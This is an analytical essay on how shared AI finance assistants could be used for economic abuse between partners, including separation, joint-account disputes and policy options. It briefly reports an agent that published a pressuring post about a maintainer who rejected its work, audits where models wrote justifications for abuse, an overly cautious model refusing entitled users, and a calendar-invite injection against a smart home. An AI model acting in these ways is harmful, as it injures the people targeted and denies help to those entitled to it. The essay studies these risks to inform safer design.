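The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). The company's own rules rank highest, followed by instructions from the app's developer and then the user. The model should set aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one or that a later message at the same level replaces. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this "chain of command" as a way to settle conflicts between the company, developers and users. Two partners who disagree are both users, so the ranking gives neither priority over the other.

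Suppose a couple plan their budget in one ChatGPT conversation on a shared login. In the morning, the woman tells it to set aside £200 a month for her evening course. That night, her husband tells it to drop the course. Both instructions have the same authority, so his replaces hers because it came later. This rule makes sense for one person, who may have changed her mind, but when two people share the conversation, it lets either override the other by giving the later instruction.

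A real model might behave better than this. OpenAI also wants its models to ask questions when the user's intention is unclear, though it admits that they do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. But the model would first have to detect that two people were typing. The Model Spec's message format labels the kind of sender, such as "developer" or "user", but has no separate label for which user sent the message.

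Developers could solve part of the problem, because their instructions take priority over users' instructions. The developer of an app for couples could instruct the model to get both partners' agreement before changing a shared budget. The app would have to tell the partners apart, which is difficult if one knows the other's passcode. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as how models should relate to teenagers.

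In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude that addresses multiple users more directly. The business that deploys Claude can tell it which users have authority over what, and Claude should generally respect that. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources, an arrangement Anthropic compares to those in complex organisations. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the interests of people who are not giving it instructions, which could include a partner without a login.

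The comparison with an organisation suits a company, which can say who approves spending. Couples seldom write this down, and the partner who pays the bills may have no more right than the other to decide how the money is used. If the business providing the assistant had to assign authority, it might choose the account owner because its system records only who owns the account. A woman could then have less say over her own wages because her husband had set up the app.

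Giving both partners equal authority would be fairer, but it leaves the assistant without a rule to follow when they disagree. Ranking users also doesn't settle whether one partner may ask what the other bought, or whether permission given early in a relationship still counts years later. Designers have to decide these things, and many will do so without considering abuse, for instance by letting anyone with the login ask anything.

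### Control without the power to spend

OpenAI tells customers that they keep control of their accounts because ChatGPT cannot take financial actions for them. This restriction does not stop an abusive partner from taking those actions.

If a man who rings his partner about every purchase connects their joint account to ChatGPT, he no longer has to watch for alerts or read statements. He can ask which shops appeared for the first time this month, or whether she has withdrawn more cash than usual, and get an answer in seconds. He can then demand the receipts or take her card. ChatGPT has moved no money, and a careful person might ask each of these questions about their own account.

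An AI assistant's advice can add authority to an abusive partner's demands. In an OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT drew up a savings plan for someone with a salary of $110,000. The plan capped restaurant meals at $450 a month and shopping at $300, and suggested waiting 24 hours before buying anything over $75. These are reasonable limits for a person to set for themselves. But if a husband asked for a similar plan for the joint account and told his wife that the AI had worked it out, she would be living on an allowance. She would not know what he had told ChatGPT about her, or whether he had asked it to set looser limits on his own spending.

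Many couples will use such a plan without coercion, and some will argue less because neither partner wrote it. It matters whether she can reject the plan or ask for another that starts from her priorities.

A partner who knows nothing about the household's money is also easy to control, so giving couples less information would not solve this. Origin's chief executive, Matt Watson, told Adamczyk that each partner should have some idea of the couple's shared finances, even if they keep some details private. A wife whose husband has always dealt with the bank might learn from a shared dashboard that he has stopped paying the mortgage.

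## How an assistant could be turned against one partner

A shared dashboard that shows a wife that her husband has stopped paying the mortgage could also show him that she has paid a deposit on a flat. An assistant could find that payment for him if he asked what had changed this month. He could also tell it to keep watching for changes, and get its help defending himself if she objects.

Researchers have mostly studied such problems outside the home. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants that were designed for one user but affected other people. It identified 118 risks, 31 of them in workplaces and other organisations and only six in households or families. Claims about how assistants could be used for economic abuse between partners are therefore largely inferred from related evidence, which is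 stronger for some routes to abuse than for others.

| Route | What goes in | What the assistant does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | A partner's payments, emails or calendar | Finds patterns and suggests reasons for them | Tested with messages and files; inferred for bank records |
| Enforcing rules | A spending limit and a feed of purchases | Checks each purchase and reports breaches | Inferred |
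| Moving money or changing access | One partner's instruction | Makes a payment or removes a user | Conflicting instructions tested in simulated workplaces; inferred for couples |
| One-sided advice | One partner's side of a dispute | Writes a plan or a justification | Tested for other digital abuse; inferred for money |
| Exposing plans | The other partner's questions and saved goals | Displays or repeats them | Documented in shared accounts; inferred for hidden savings |

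In all five, a person starts the abuse. *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, calls this "chatbot-enabled" abuse, because the user wants to cause harm and the chatbot helps (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026). Abuse is "chatbot-driven" when the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, for example by sending its user unwanted sexual messages.

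The distinction is useful for deciding who is responsible, but the report leaves AI agents and voice assistants such as Alexa out of its main scope, and its main examples of enabled abuse are stalking, harassment and grooming. There was little earlier work to draw on. Of the 2,345 studies a search returned, only 16 dealt with chatbots and violence against women.

### Drawing conclusions from purchases

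It takes some thought to see what the payments on a bank statement mean together. Suppose a woman stops buying coffee on the way to work, buys petrol on the far side of town, and pays £90 to a firm her husband has never heard of. He might miss all of this, but an assistant that can read the account could identify the firm as a family solicitor and suggest that she is saving up.

The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed show that AI agents can do something similar with other records. Agents given one person's messages, emails, calendar and documents could piece together scattered details to draw sensitive conclusions about that person's friends and relatives, who had never used the assistant. Card payments are a different kind of record, so extending these findings to their use against a partner is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since each payment comes with a date, an amount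 and usually the name of a shop.

The woman suffers if the conclusion is right, because her husband learns of her plans before she is ready, but a wrong conclusion may also harm her. For example, if the assistant lists an affair as a possible explanation for a hotel payment that was really for a colleague's leaving lunch, a jealous man has an accusation that seems to come from a neutral source. McGlynn and colleagues cite research in which people trusted AI more than they trusted other people, even when they knew the AI was flawed.

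If a husband asked his sister to go through the bank statements with him, she would probably ask what he was looking for, and she might phone his wife afterwards. An assistant has only his questions and the bank records, which may not show that his wife is afraid of him. Safety filters may not help either, because, as McGlynn and colleagues point out, they often check one message at a time and miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

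### Enforcing a spending rule

A man who checks his partner's receipts by hand has limited time and will eventually let a small purchase pass. An assistant could apply the same rule to every purchase for years. OpenAI's background agents can already read information, but not change it, without being asked, and monitoring purchases requires only reading.

When an assistant monitors a spending limit, the person subject to it loses the small exceptions that made the limit bearable. Suppose she spends £23 on medicine for a feverish child when the limit is £20. Someone who knew about the fever would say nothing, but the assistant would report the purchase unless its instructions allowed for medicine, and her partner controls those instructions. He can also deny that he is checking up on her, because the app flagged the purchase and he only passed it on.

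Such a rule falls somewhere between enabling and driving abuse. The man gives one instruction in January, and the assistant is still sending him reports in June. McGlynn and colleagues warn that agents could merge the two kinds of abuse into a single process that doesn't need a command at each step. They describe an agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected. It then searched the web for personal information about the person who ran the project and published a blog post to pressure them. This was a single incident and didn't involve a couple. A spending monitor would need far less independence, since it would only have to keep following its instructions.

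Nobody appears to have tested or documented an assistant enforcing a partner's spending rule. The nearest evidence comes from people who share a chatbot subscription. Chen and colleagues report that some account members looked through the others' chat histories to check whether they were following the rules. Those being checked edited their questions, deleted their histories or moved to a private account. Some parents who shared an account with their children required them to ask permission before using it. Supervision that may suit a ten-year-old takes away an adult's control over ordinary decisions when a partner imposes it.

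Someone who dislikes a shared subscription can usually buy their own. A woman whose wages go into an account that her partner monitors has no such easy alternative, so she is more likely to change what she buys.

### Acting on one partner's word

At one partner's instruction, an assistant with permission to act could transfer savings or remove the other partner from the app that controls the heating. The other partner may find out only when her card fails at a till or the house is cold.

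Tests suggest that AI models still have some trouble serving people who disagree. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one exercise, several employees gave the model instructions, and it had to choose the right ones and carry them out correctly. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wanted to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement 94.2% of the time when the instructions were compatible, but 86.8% of the time when they conflicted.

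Yang and colleagues gave every simulated employee a level of authority from one to ten, so each conflict had a correct answer. Spouses have no such ranking, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Yang and colleagues say that in real products authority should come from an explicit policy based on things like ownership, delegation and consent. In a couple, these can conflict. For example, one partner may own the account while the other has never consented to the transfer.

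Assistants can also mistake one person for another. Chen and colleagues describe personal agents that accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was their owner, and voice systems that confused people who sounded alike. An abusive partner will seldom need to exploit such mistakes, because he often knows the passcode or owns the account. eSafety describes a more technical attack, in which researchers used doctored calendar invitations to turn off a smart home's lights and open its blinds. Most abusers lack the skill for this, but it shows that an assistant may act on words its owner never meant as an instruction.

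People carrying out such requests can hesitate. If a man asked a relative to take his wife's name off the car app, the relative would probably want to check with her first, especially the day after an argument. An assistant could also check with her, if its designers had built in that step. Abusers have already used ordinary apps to move money and remove partners' access, but their use of AI assistants to do this is an inference.

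### Making control sound reasonable

A partner can also misuse an assistant by having it write for him. He can present a savings plan as the AI's own idea, or ask for a message telling his wife that she is careless with money and leave out what he spends himself. A friend of the couple would remember if he had recently bought a motorbike, but the assistant may know only what he tells it. The message may be calm and well organised, so she has to argue with a text that sounds more reasonable than he does, and relatives who read it may take his side.

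A survivor who writes as jessmaeve recounts in *Chapter One* how her partner's AI "analysis" turned his suspicion into control. This single self-published account does not show that he used AI to control her money. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises a joint study that found commercial AI products could be useful to people who practise coercive control.

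The most detailed figures come from *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), which measured how readily six AI systems would justify digital abuse of a woman. On 21 December 2025, the researchers sent each system 1,600 requests for a short message in the abuser's voice justifying his behaviour.

The requests covered four kinds of abuse: sharing intimate images, tracking or monitoring, sexual harassment, and threats. The researchers combined these with five relationships, from a wife or live-in partner to a stranger. They also varied whether the woman had ever consented and how strongly she had resisted. This produced 320 scenarios, each worded five ways.

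| System | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

A reply that opened with a warning and then supplied the justification counted as compliance, because the user still got what he wanted. Most of Claude's 54 failures were replies like this. Counting only replies without a warning would have lowered its compliance rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

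Lyu and colleagues then tested whether the relationship affected compliance. They gave each system 300 pairs of requests that were identical except for the description of the woman. One request in each pair called her a partner, such as "my wife", and the other called her something like "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often when she was described as a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often. The other four systems complied with nearly every request, so the description could make little difference.

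Those multiples exaggerate how much the label matters across all requests, because the researchers drew the pairs mainly from situations where a system had already complied. Across the full set of 1,600, ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 15.3% of requests about a wife or live-in partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude complied with 9.4% (30 of 320) and 0.3% (one of 320), respectively.

Part of the gap may be innocent, because many couples agree to share their locations, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to track a stranger. Claude failed most often on tracking and monitoring, and in 29 of its 54 failures the woman had shown only implicit discomfort, such as silence. But agreed location sharing cannot explain the whole gap, since ChatGPT complied with 9% of the requests in which the woman had taken defensive action, such as blocking the man, reporting him or consulting a lawyer.

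All six systems refused almost every request when Lyu and colleagues added a short preamble saying that the request would be judged under the European Union's directive on violence against women. When criticised afterwards, ChatGPT and Claude agreed that their answers had been harmful, but both complied with about 96% of the same requests when the researchers repeated them in new conversations that day. A woman who found such a message on her partner's laptop therefore could not change the assistant's answers in later conversations by arguing with it.

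The audit did not test economic abuse; the closest it came was including "resource pressure" in its definition of digital threats. Its requests typically described a woman's resistance and asked the system to justify ignoring it. A man who wants to ration his wife's spending can instead ask for help with a household budget and never mention that she objects. Systems would probably refuse that request less often, and refusing every request like it would deny help to people who simply want a budget.

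In June 2026 the same three researchers, with Lyu now listed as Chang, tested seven systems, including newer models, in *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026). This time, a woman asks for a letter apologising to her boyfriend for resisting location tracking and promising to accept it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write it in all nine languages tested. The other five systems together declined outright in 70% of the English cases but only 20% of the Chinese ones. The results for the two best systems are encouraging, but they cannot show whether the gap between wives and strangers has closed, because the request came from the victim and every case involved a boyfriend. The test also did not concern money.

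### Exposing plans and savings

A partner who is planning to leave may herself give the assistant the most dangerous information. She might ask how much a deposit costs, or set a savings goal with a name that reveals her plan. D'Rosario (2025) points out in *AI's Next Safety Test* that a question about how to leave safely may stay in a chatbot's visible sidebar, where anyone who shares the device can open it. He was writing in November 2025 about ChatGPT, which lacked the quick-exit button, common on domestic violence websites, that takes the user straight to a harmless page.

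This kind of exposure has already happened in shared accounts, though the evidence is not specifically about savings. Chen and colleagues report that private questions about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved. Deleting a conversation may not prevent this, because in some systems with shared memory, deletion did not consistently remove the information for every user.

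A voice assistant can reveal one partner's secret by answering the other's question aloud. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a set of tests for voice systems, includes a case in which someone tells a shared assistant something in apparent privacy and another person questions it hours later. The assistant has to remember who told it what, and recognise that even an ordinary calendar entry may be private because of who shared it. If one partner has an appointment with a divorce lawyer on Thursday at two, for example, answering the other's casual question about Thursday could put the first partner in danger.

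Yang and colleagues tested a similar skill in a simulated workplace, where models guarded confidential records such as a salary database. Some of the employees lied about having permission to see them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round of conversation but 91.1 by the tenth, and an abusive partner can ask more than ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An assistant that was equally cautious at home might keep a woman's savings secret but also refuse to tell her the balance of her joint account.

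An assistant that hasn't been told to keep one partner's escape fund private might report it as good news in a summary of the household's progress. A friend would know not to mention it in front of the other partner. One woman lost her savings because of a payment app notification about birthday money. The risk that an assistant will reveal an escape fund in conversation is inferred from that case and from the tests.

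### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana earns £1,200 a month and Ben earns £3,000. Ben owns the account for their household assistant, which can read both partners' bank accounts. He asks it to report every purchase over £20 that Ana makes.

The couple may have agreed on this. They are saving for a deposit, and Ana suggested the report because she loses track of what she puts on her card. She gets the same report on Ben's purchases. When she spends £45 on shoes, Ben sees it and says nothing, because she has kept to the plan. In the spring she says she is tired of the reports, and he turns them off.

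Or Ben may have announced the rule after an argument. Ana agreed because the last time she refused him something, he stopped paying her phone bill. He gets a report on her, but she does not get one on him. When the shoes appear in the report, he asks why the old pair wouldn't do, and keeps asking until she returns them. She does not ask him to turn the report off, and by spring she has stopped buying shoes.

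Ben makes the same request, word for word, in both homes, and the assistant, like the bank that sends the purchase alerts, may be unable to tell the two homes apart. The second household may even look better in the spending records, because Ana now buys less and the savings grow faster, so an assistant that judged the plan by the balance would count it a success.

The £20 limit can also put Ana at a disadvantage. It is 1.7% of her monthly pay, and the same share of Ben's would be £50. If Ana does the family's food shopping, nearly every trip will appear in the report, and she will look like the one who spends the money. She could make two small trips instead of one, but that would take more time and add bus fares.

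Ben could do more harm with a budget than with the report. If the couple's bills come to £1,800 a month and they want to save another £600, an assistant could divide that £2,400 in several ways.

| How they divide bills and savings | Ana has left | Ben has left |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays half | £0 | £1,800 |
| Each pays in proportion to income | £514 | £1,286 |
| They pool everything and split what remains | £900 | £900 |

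Each of these is a recognised way to run a household, and the assistant could present any of them as fair. If Ben asks for an equal split, the arithmetic will be correct, but Ana will have to ask him for money even to buy a sandwich. She could object that paying half is at least twice as hard for her as it is for him, but she may see only the finished plan. She pays half unless she is in the home where she can refuse, in which case she asks for the split in the second or third row.

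### Whether a shared assistant helps the weaker partner

*Can Couples Use AI To Manage Money Together?*, a marketing page from the budgeting company Origin, makes a good argument that an assistant could give Ana more power. In many couples, one partner becomes the "finance person" by habit, and the other depends on that partner to explain the numbers. If both can question the same AI adviser, neither has to wait until the other is free or in a good mood. Asking a machine how much is in the savings account is also less embarrassing than asking a spouse for the third time in a month.

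This is probably right for many couples. A woman who does all the shopping but has never understood the pension could learn a lot in an evening, and her husband might be relieved. But Origin offers no figures showing that this happens, and its argument holds only if the less informed partner lacks nothing but information.

Ben also owns the account, so Ana might have to use his login, and he could read her questions afterwards. On a service such as Origin she would have her own access, which is an improvement. She could ask what Ben spends, and might discover that the deposit is growing slowly because of him. But Origin also says that its adviser can answer questions about each partner's individual spending, so Ben could still examine her purchases. Ana would have the same access to the facts as Ben, but unlike him, she would be afraid to bring them up.

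The facts could still help Ana. If she learned that Ben had run up debts or fallen behind with the rent, she could take that to a debt adviser or a lawyer without confronting him. She would need to ask without Ben finding out, and Origin does not say on its page whether one partner can see the other's questions. An assistant with her own login might serve her better than a shared one, because it could explain the joint account to her without showing Ben her own account. Ben would then have to get into her phone to read her questions, but he may already know the passcode.

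## Separation and disputed instructions

If Ana left Ben, he could stop seeing what she buys and still control much of her money. Post-separation abuse is abuse that continues or begins after the relationship ends. Money is well suited to this kind of abuse because an ex-partner can withhold a payment or refuse a signature without meeting the other person. Separation also creates a new problem for a shared assistant, since two people with equal rights to an account may give it incompatible instructions.

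### Economic abuse after a separation

*Types of Economic Abuse in Postseparation Lives of Women Experiencing IPV* (intimate partner violence), by Kaittila, Hakovirta and Kainulainen (2022), analyses interviews with 11 Finnish women who had left violent partners. Some of the men destroyed the women's belongings or interfered with their jobs. Others dragged out the divorce, withheld child support, stole property, or used money matters as an excuse to stay in contact. The researchers chose these interviews because they contained such accounts, so the sample cannot show how common the behaviour is.

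Wilson-Garwood reports that in the 2024 British survey, 10% of mothers said an abuser had refused to pay child support in the past year, or had paid it unreliably, despite being able to pay. Of all the women surveyed, 3% said a partner or ex-partner had blocked or delayed the sale of a joint property to harm them. Of the women who had experienced economic abuse, 17% said the abuser had used the family courts against them. However, a parent who keeps going back to court may also have a genuine case.

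Separated women generally report more economic abuse than women who are still with their partners. *Men's Economic Abuse Toward Women in Sweden* suggests that some women may see the relationship more clearly after leaving it, so part of the difference may come from recognising past abuse.

Joint accounts are easy to exploit after a separation. Royal interviewed 21 women who were getting help from support organisations, and some said an abuser kept taking money from a joint account after they separated. A team leader at the charity Southall Black Sisters described a couple in their late 80s who had shared an account since their early 20s. A court had ordered the husband out of the house, but the order didn't cover the account, and he kept withdrawing their retirement money and living in five-star hotels. His wife had Parkinson's disease and needed the money for her care. The bank called the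 matter a "personal conflict".

*Locked into a mortgage, locked out of my home* (Cartwright, 2024) describes a woman it calls Barbara, whose husband injured her so badly that she spent several weeks in hospital. He took tens of thousands of pounds from her account and emptied the joint account that paid the mortgage and insurance. Barbara later discovered credit cards he had taken out in her name. She was homeless for three years before the divorce was final, and then spent her share of the house on debts he had run up in joint names.

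Debts discovered this late can lead people to return to their partners. A support worker told Royal about a woman who had fled with a purse full of credit and store cards and did not know what they were. The woman wondered whether going back to her partner would be easier than facing the debt alone.

### Joint mortgages and child support

A joint mortgage can tie two people together for years after they part. Cartwright's report draws on an Opinium survey of 1,178 British women who had held a joint mortgage with a partner or ex-partner in the previous two years. One in eight said their partner or ex-partner had used the mortgage to abuse them economically, either during the relationship or afterwards. Of those roughly 150 women, 78% said this had stopped them leaving him or an unsafe home.

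The abuse works because the borrowers usually have joint and several liability, so each owes the lender the whole debt. If the payment is £1,000 a month and the man stops paying his half, the lender can demand the full £1,000 from the woman, even if only he lives in the house. He can also refuse to sign for a lower interest rate, or disrupt viewings when she tries to sell. Some abusers made small "token" payments to hold off repossession, which kept the woman tied to the loan.

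A divorce court can award a woman the home, but the mortgage lender is not a party to the case and may keep both names on the loan if it decides she can't afford it on her own income. The BBC's *I'm trapped in a joint mortgage with my abuser* describes a woman who was still in this position more than a decade after she left.

An ex-partner can also use child support to cause financial harm, and in Australia this can cost the mother more than he withholds. Cook, Byrt and colleagues (2024), in *Postseparation Financial Abuse Perpetrated Through Government Systems*, explain that the government reduces a separated parent's family payments by about 50 cents for every dollar of child support. When the parents arrange the payments privately, as about half do, the reduction is based on the amount she is due, even if he doesn't pay it. If the father agrees to pay A$400 a month and pays nothing, she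 loses the A$400 and nearly A$200 in benefits. He can also file his tax returns years late, which may leave her having to repay benefits she has already spent.

Cook and colleagues surveyed 540 separated parents, recruited largely through the social media pages of a single mothers' organisation. Shepparton News reports that four in five of more than 500 separated mothers, probably in the same survey, said an ex-partner had used the child support scheme to abuse them financially. Mothers with a grievance were more likely to see the survey and answer it, so the true share is probably lower. By December 2024, 153,694 parents owed A$1.9 billion in child support, an average of about A$12,400 each, though some of them could not pay.

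In June 2025, after reviewing more than 270 complaints, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia, which runs the child support scheme, did too little to identify and respond to this abuse. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Weaponising Child Support* reports that the law also required survivors to disclose sensitive information to their former partners. A year later, Services Australia published a strategy for preventing such abuse.

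### How separation changes earlier consent

Ana let the assistant read her bank account because she and Ben were saving for a home. When they separate, the permission stays in place, so Ben can still see finances she agreed to share with him as a partner, even though they are now on opposite sides of a legal dispute. Her balance shows him how long she could pay a solicitor, and so how poor a settlement she might accept. Her payments may also reveal where she has moved.

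It would be reasonable to treat her consent as lasting only as long as the purpose she gave it for, but it is hard to know when that purpose has ended. Couples part and get back together, and Cartwright cites an estimate by the charity Refuge that victims try to leave seven times on average before they succeed. One partner may also decide to leave months before the other finds out. An app that asked both of them to confirm they were still a couple might force her to lie or reveal her plan.

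Some permissions should also continue after the relationship ends. The mortgage payment still has to leave the joint account each month after a couple separate, and missing it would damage both their credit records. Permission to look at a partner's spending or give instructions about her money should end much sooner than an arrangement to pay a bill they both owe.

### What banks do with a disputed joint account

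A joint account mandate usually lets either holder act alone, and banks follow it until somebody reports a dispute. Under HSBC's terms, as quoted in a 2020 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service (which settles complaints against British financial firms), the bank may cancel the right to act alone once one holder reports a dispute, and require all holders to agree before it pays out any money.

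The customer in that case, Mr T, had added his partner to an account he had held alone for many years. After they separated, he believed the bank had blocked her, but in July 2019 she withdrew £5,900. The ombudsman rejected his complaint because he could not show a block had existed and HSBC was unlikely to have agreed to one. If a bank shut out only one holder, the other could empty the account or run up an overdraft that both would owe.

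This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't cover the period before anyone reports the dispute. In a case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a woman thought nobody could use a joint account until the bank had received some missing identity documents. Her ex-partner transferred all the money out. The bank replied that it had not known of any dispute and that either of them had been free to withdraw the money.

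Account restrictions can also hurt people. The consumer guide Rest Less warns that both holders must agree to unfreeze a frozen account, so an ex-partner can keep it frozen by refusing. In New Zealand, a man asked his bank to block all the accounts he shared with his former partner, and she fell into financial difficulty. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Woman's account caught up in blocked joint accounts* (2015) says the bank was right to protect the shared money. But the bank had also blocked an account in her name alone, because it mistook him for an owner when he was only an authorised signatory. The bank paid her $500.

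A bank can also apply a freeze unevenly, as HSBC did to a customer known as Mrs B. In July 2020, after an argument with her husband, she moved about £3,000 out of their joint account and put £500 back. He had passed £8,000 through the account a week earlier. He told HSBC that she had disappeared, that he was worried about her mental health and that she had drained the account. HSBC recorded her as mentally incapable and froze the account without contacting her. Two days later it lifted the freeze so that he could move the remaining £623.22 to his own account, then froze it again. Mrs B could not use the account until October, after the bank received a doctor's letter.

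In 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service decided that HSBC had been right to freeze the account, because the couple were plainly in dispute. But it found that HSBC was wrong to rely on the husband's word and to let him do what he had accused his wife of doing. HSBC had to apologise and pay her £300. The award was lower because she had another account to live on. The ombudsman left it to the courts to decide who owned the money.

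Closing a joint account raises similar problems. Support workers told Royal that banks often ask for the abuser's signature, which forces the victim to contact him again, though some abusers had closed joint accounts without the woman's knowledge. The rules vary between banks. At Santander, according to another Financial Ombudsman Service decision, either holder could close the account, but both had to agree before one of them could take it over.

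Making a complaint may also require the other account holder's cooperation. The British ombudsman generally wants both customers' consent before it considers a complaint about a joint account, though it made an exception for Mr T. The Business Post's *Joint account holders left exposed as Ombudsman restrictions bite again* reports that the Irish ombudsman has no power to proceed without both holders' consent.

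### Court orders and financial disclosure

A court can stop a spouse from moving assets out of reach before it divides them. In California the orders are automatic. They bind the spouse filing for divorce as soon as the case is filed, and the other spouse upon receiving the papers. Neither may then transfer or hide property without the other's written consent or the court's permission, except in the usual course of business or for the necessities of life. In England and Wales, a spouse has to apply for an order and show that the other is about to move assets to defeat the applicant's claim.

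These orders have limits. Ben could empty an account on Friday night, before Ana has spoken to a solicitor. If they never married, Ana can't use the divorce courts, and Cartwright points out that cohabiting couples can rely only on ordinary property law. Although an order binds Ben, the company that runs the assistant may never hear of it.

Divorcing spouses in both places must also disclose their finances in full, including income, savings and debts. Under English law, that duty would not entitle Ben to get Ana's statements early through the assistant. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled against a wife whose brothers had secretly copied her husband's files from an office computer system. He still had to disclose his finances through the court, but she could not keep the copies. Ana would likewise choose what to hand over, with legal advice, and answer to a judge if she left something out.

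### Planners and lawyers who serve both spouses

Financial planners have dealt with disputed instructions for much longer than software designers have. CFP Board's *Navigating Divorce and Other Conflicts with Married Clients*, a guide from the body that certifies many American planners, starts from the principle that a married couple are two clients. A planner who learns that one of them intends to divorce has several duties.

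The planner must find out whether either spouse can withdraw money alone, and then protect the assets or warn the couple of the risk. The planner may not advise either spouse on matters the divorce will settle, such as who should get the house. The planner must refuse one spouse's instruction about marital property if it would seriously harm the other, unless the other consents or an exception applies. Routine transactions may continue. A planner whose firm also holds the assets may have to follow the account agreement. In an emergency, the planner may act to prevent significant harm, for example when a victim of abuse needs money to live independently.

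In the guide's main example, a husband tells his planner over golf that he plans to file for divorce. Two weeks later he asks for $50,000 from the couple's joint account, and the planner moves it to the husband's own account. CFP Board concludes that the planner should have refused to transfer the money without the wife's approval. The husband often requested changes to their joint accounts, but this request was neither routine nor urgent.

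Secrets are harder to handle. If a wife tells the planner in confidence that she is leaving, the planner must not tell her husband. But if she doesn't tell him herself within a reasonable time, the planner must stop acting for the couple, without telling him why. He may well guess the reason anyway if he suddenly receives a letter ending the couple's ten-year relationship with their planner.

Lawyers' rules are stricter. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, on which most US states base their own, a lawyer cannot represent two clients against each other in the same court case, even if both agree. A lawyer who once acted for a couple generally cannot represent one spouse in their divorce unless the other consents in writing.

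These rules apply only partly to an AI assistant. The planner knew about the divorce because the husband told him, whereas an assistant may receive only a request for money. An assistant run by the couple's own bank would probably fall under something like the exception for firms that hold the assets, and so would have to follow the mandate. The ban on advising either side carries over well. If Ben asks whether he should move the savings before Ana sees a lawyer, an assistant that also works for Ana should not answer.

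In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) examined conversations from two existing datasets in which people asked chatbots for help with break-ups. They concluded that the advice put people at risk, particularly those leaving violent partners. Their analysis was exploratory and concerned advice to one person at a time.

### Ana, Ben and £18,000

Suppose Ana and Ben are now separating. Their joint account holds £18,000, and either of them can make payments from it without the other's approval. They have also let the assistant make payments from it. One evening, Ben asks the assistant to move £17,500 to his own account, and Ana asks it to send £1,500 to a letting agent as the deposit on a flat. The requests total £19,000, so the account cannot cover both.

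| Policy | Ben's £17,500 | Ana's £1,500 | Who is worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever asks | Goes through if he asks first | Fails if he has asked first | Whoever asks second |
| Require both to agree | Waits for Ana | Waits for Ben | Whoever needs money sooner, or is afraid of the other |
| Freeze everything | Blocked | Blocked | Whoever has no other money |
| Hold large transfers, but allow each £1,500 a month | Held | Goes through | Whoever has a large, urgent cost |

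An assistant that obeys whoever asks complies fully with the mandate. If Ben asks first, £500 is left and Ana loses the flat. If Ana asks first, his transfer fails, but he can ask again for £16,500 and empty the account. The policy can help a victim, since Ana could quietly move £9,000 before Ben knew she was leaving. But it favours whichever partner is quicker and less scrupulous, and if Ana has no income, she could have nothing to live on by the next morning.

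If both must agree, Ben cannot take the savings unless Ana approves, which she may do if she is frightened of him. The rule is worse for her own payment to a letting agent, because the assistant has to ask Ben to approve it and he will learn that she is moving out. He earns £3,000 a month, so he can refuse for as long as he likes. If Ana has no other income, she has to negotiate with him even to buy groceries.

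Freezing everything affects each person differently depending on what money they have elsewhere, even though it looks neutral. Ben can live on his salary. Ana cannot pay the deposit, and if her wages of £1,200 go into the joint account, she cannot use those either. Unless the freeze makes an exception for bills, the rent and electricity also go unpaid. Ben could also trigger the freeze deliberately by reporting a dispute on the day Ana leaves.

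With a monthly allowance of £1,500 each, Ana gets her flat and most of the savings stay in the account. If the allowance were £500, she would need three months to draw the deposit and would lose the flat. But at £1,500, the two of them could empty the account in six months, and Ben could draw his share every month even if he didn't need it. The allowance has to cover the cost of leaving as well as food, and Ana must be able to draw it without telling Ben what it is for.

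This policy still hurts some people. Ben may owe a roofer £4,000 for work on the couple's home. Or Ana may be the abusive partner, and Ben may be trying to move his savings out of her reach after she has taken his wages for years. The hold would then delay him while letting her draw £1,500 a month.

This policy is still the best of the four, mainly because its mistakes are easier to undo. If the £17,500 turns out to be Ben's, he can have it once they agree or a court decides. Ana may never recover money Ben has already spent, and the letting agent won't hold the flat for her until the divorce is over. The policy also works tolerably well whichever of them is the abuser, which matters because the assistant can't know.

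However, an assistant can hold only the transfers that people ask it to make. The mandate still lets Ben act alone, so he can move the £17,500 himself in his banking app. To stop that, the bank would have to apply the hold, or Ana would have to report the dispute and accept whatever restrictions follow.

### Ownership and blame

An assistant should not try to work out who owns the £18,000. Ben may have paid in most of it while Ana paid for the food, and the name on an account does not determine who owns the money. CFP Board tells planners to avoid saying whether property belongs to one spouse or both, which is a legal question that depends on state law. An assistant that split the money in proportion to deposits would be making a divorce settlement without evidence of what Ana had spent on food over the years.

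The assistant also should not decide who is the abuser. Both partners may sound frightened, and Ben may describe Ana's £1,500 as theft. HSBC's treatment of Mrs B shows the harm an institution can do by accepting the account of whoever rings first. An assistant can recognise that two instructions conflict without deciding who is to blame. It can also take a report of abuse seriously, and tell the person where to get help, without repeating the report to the other partner.

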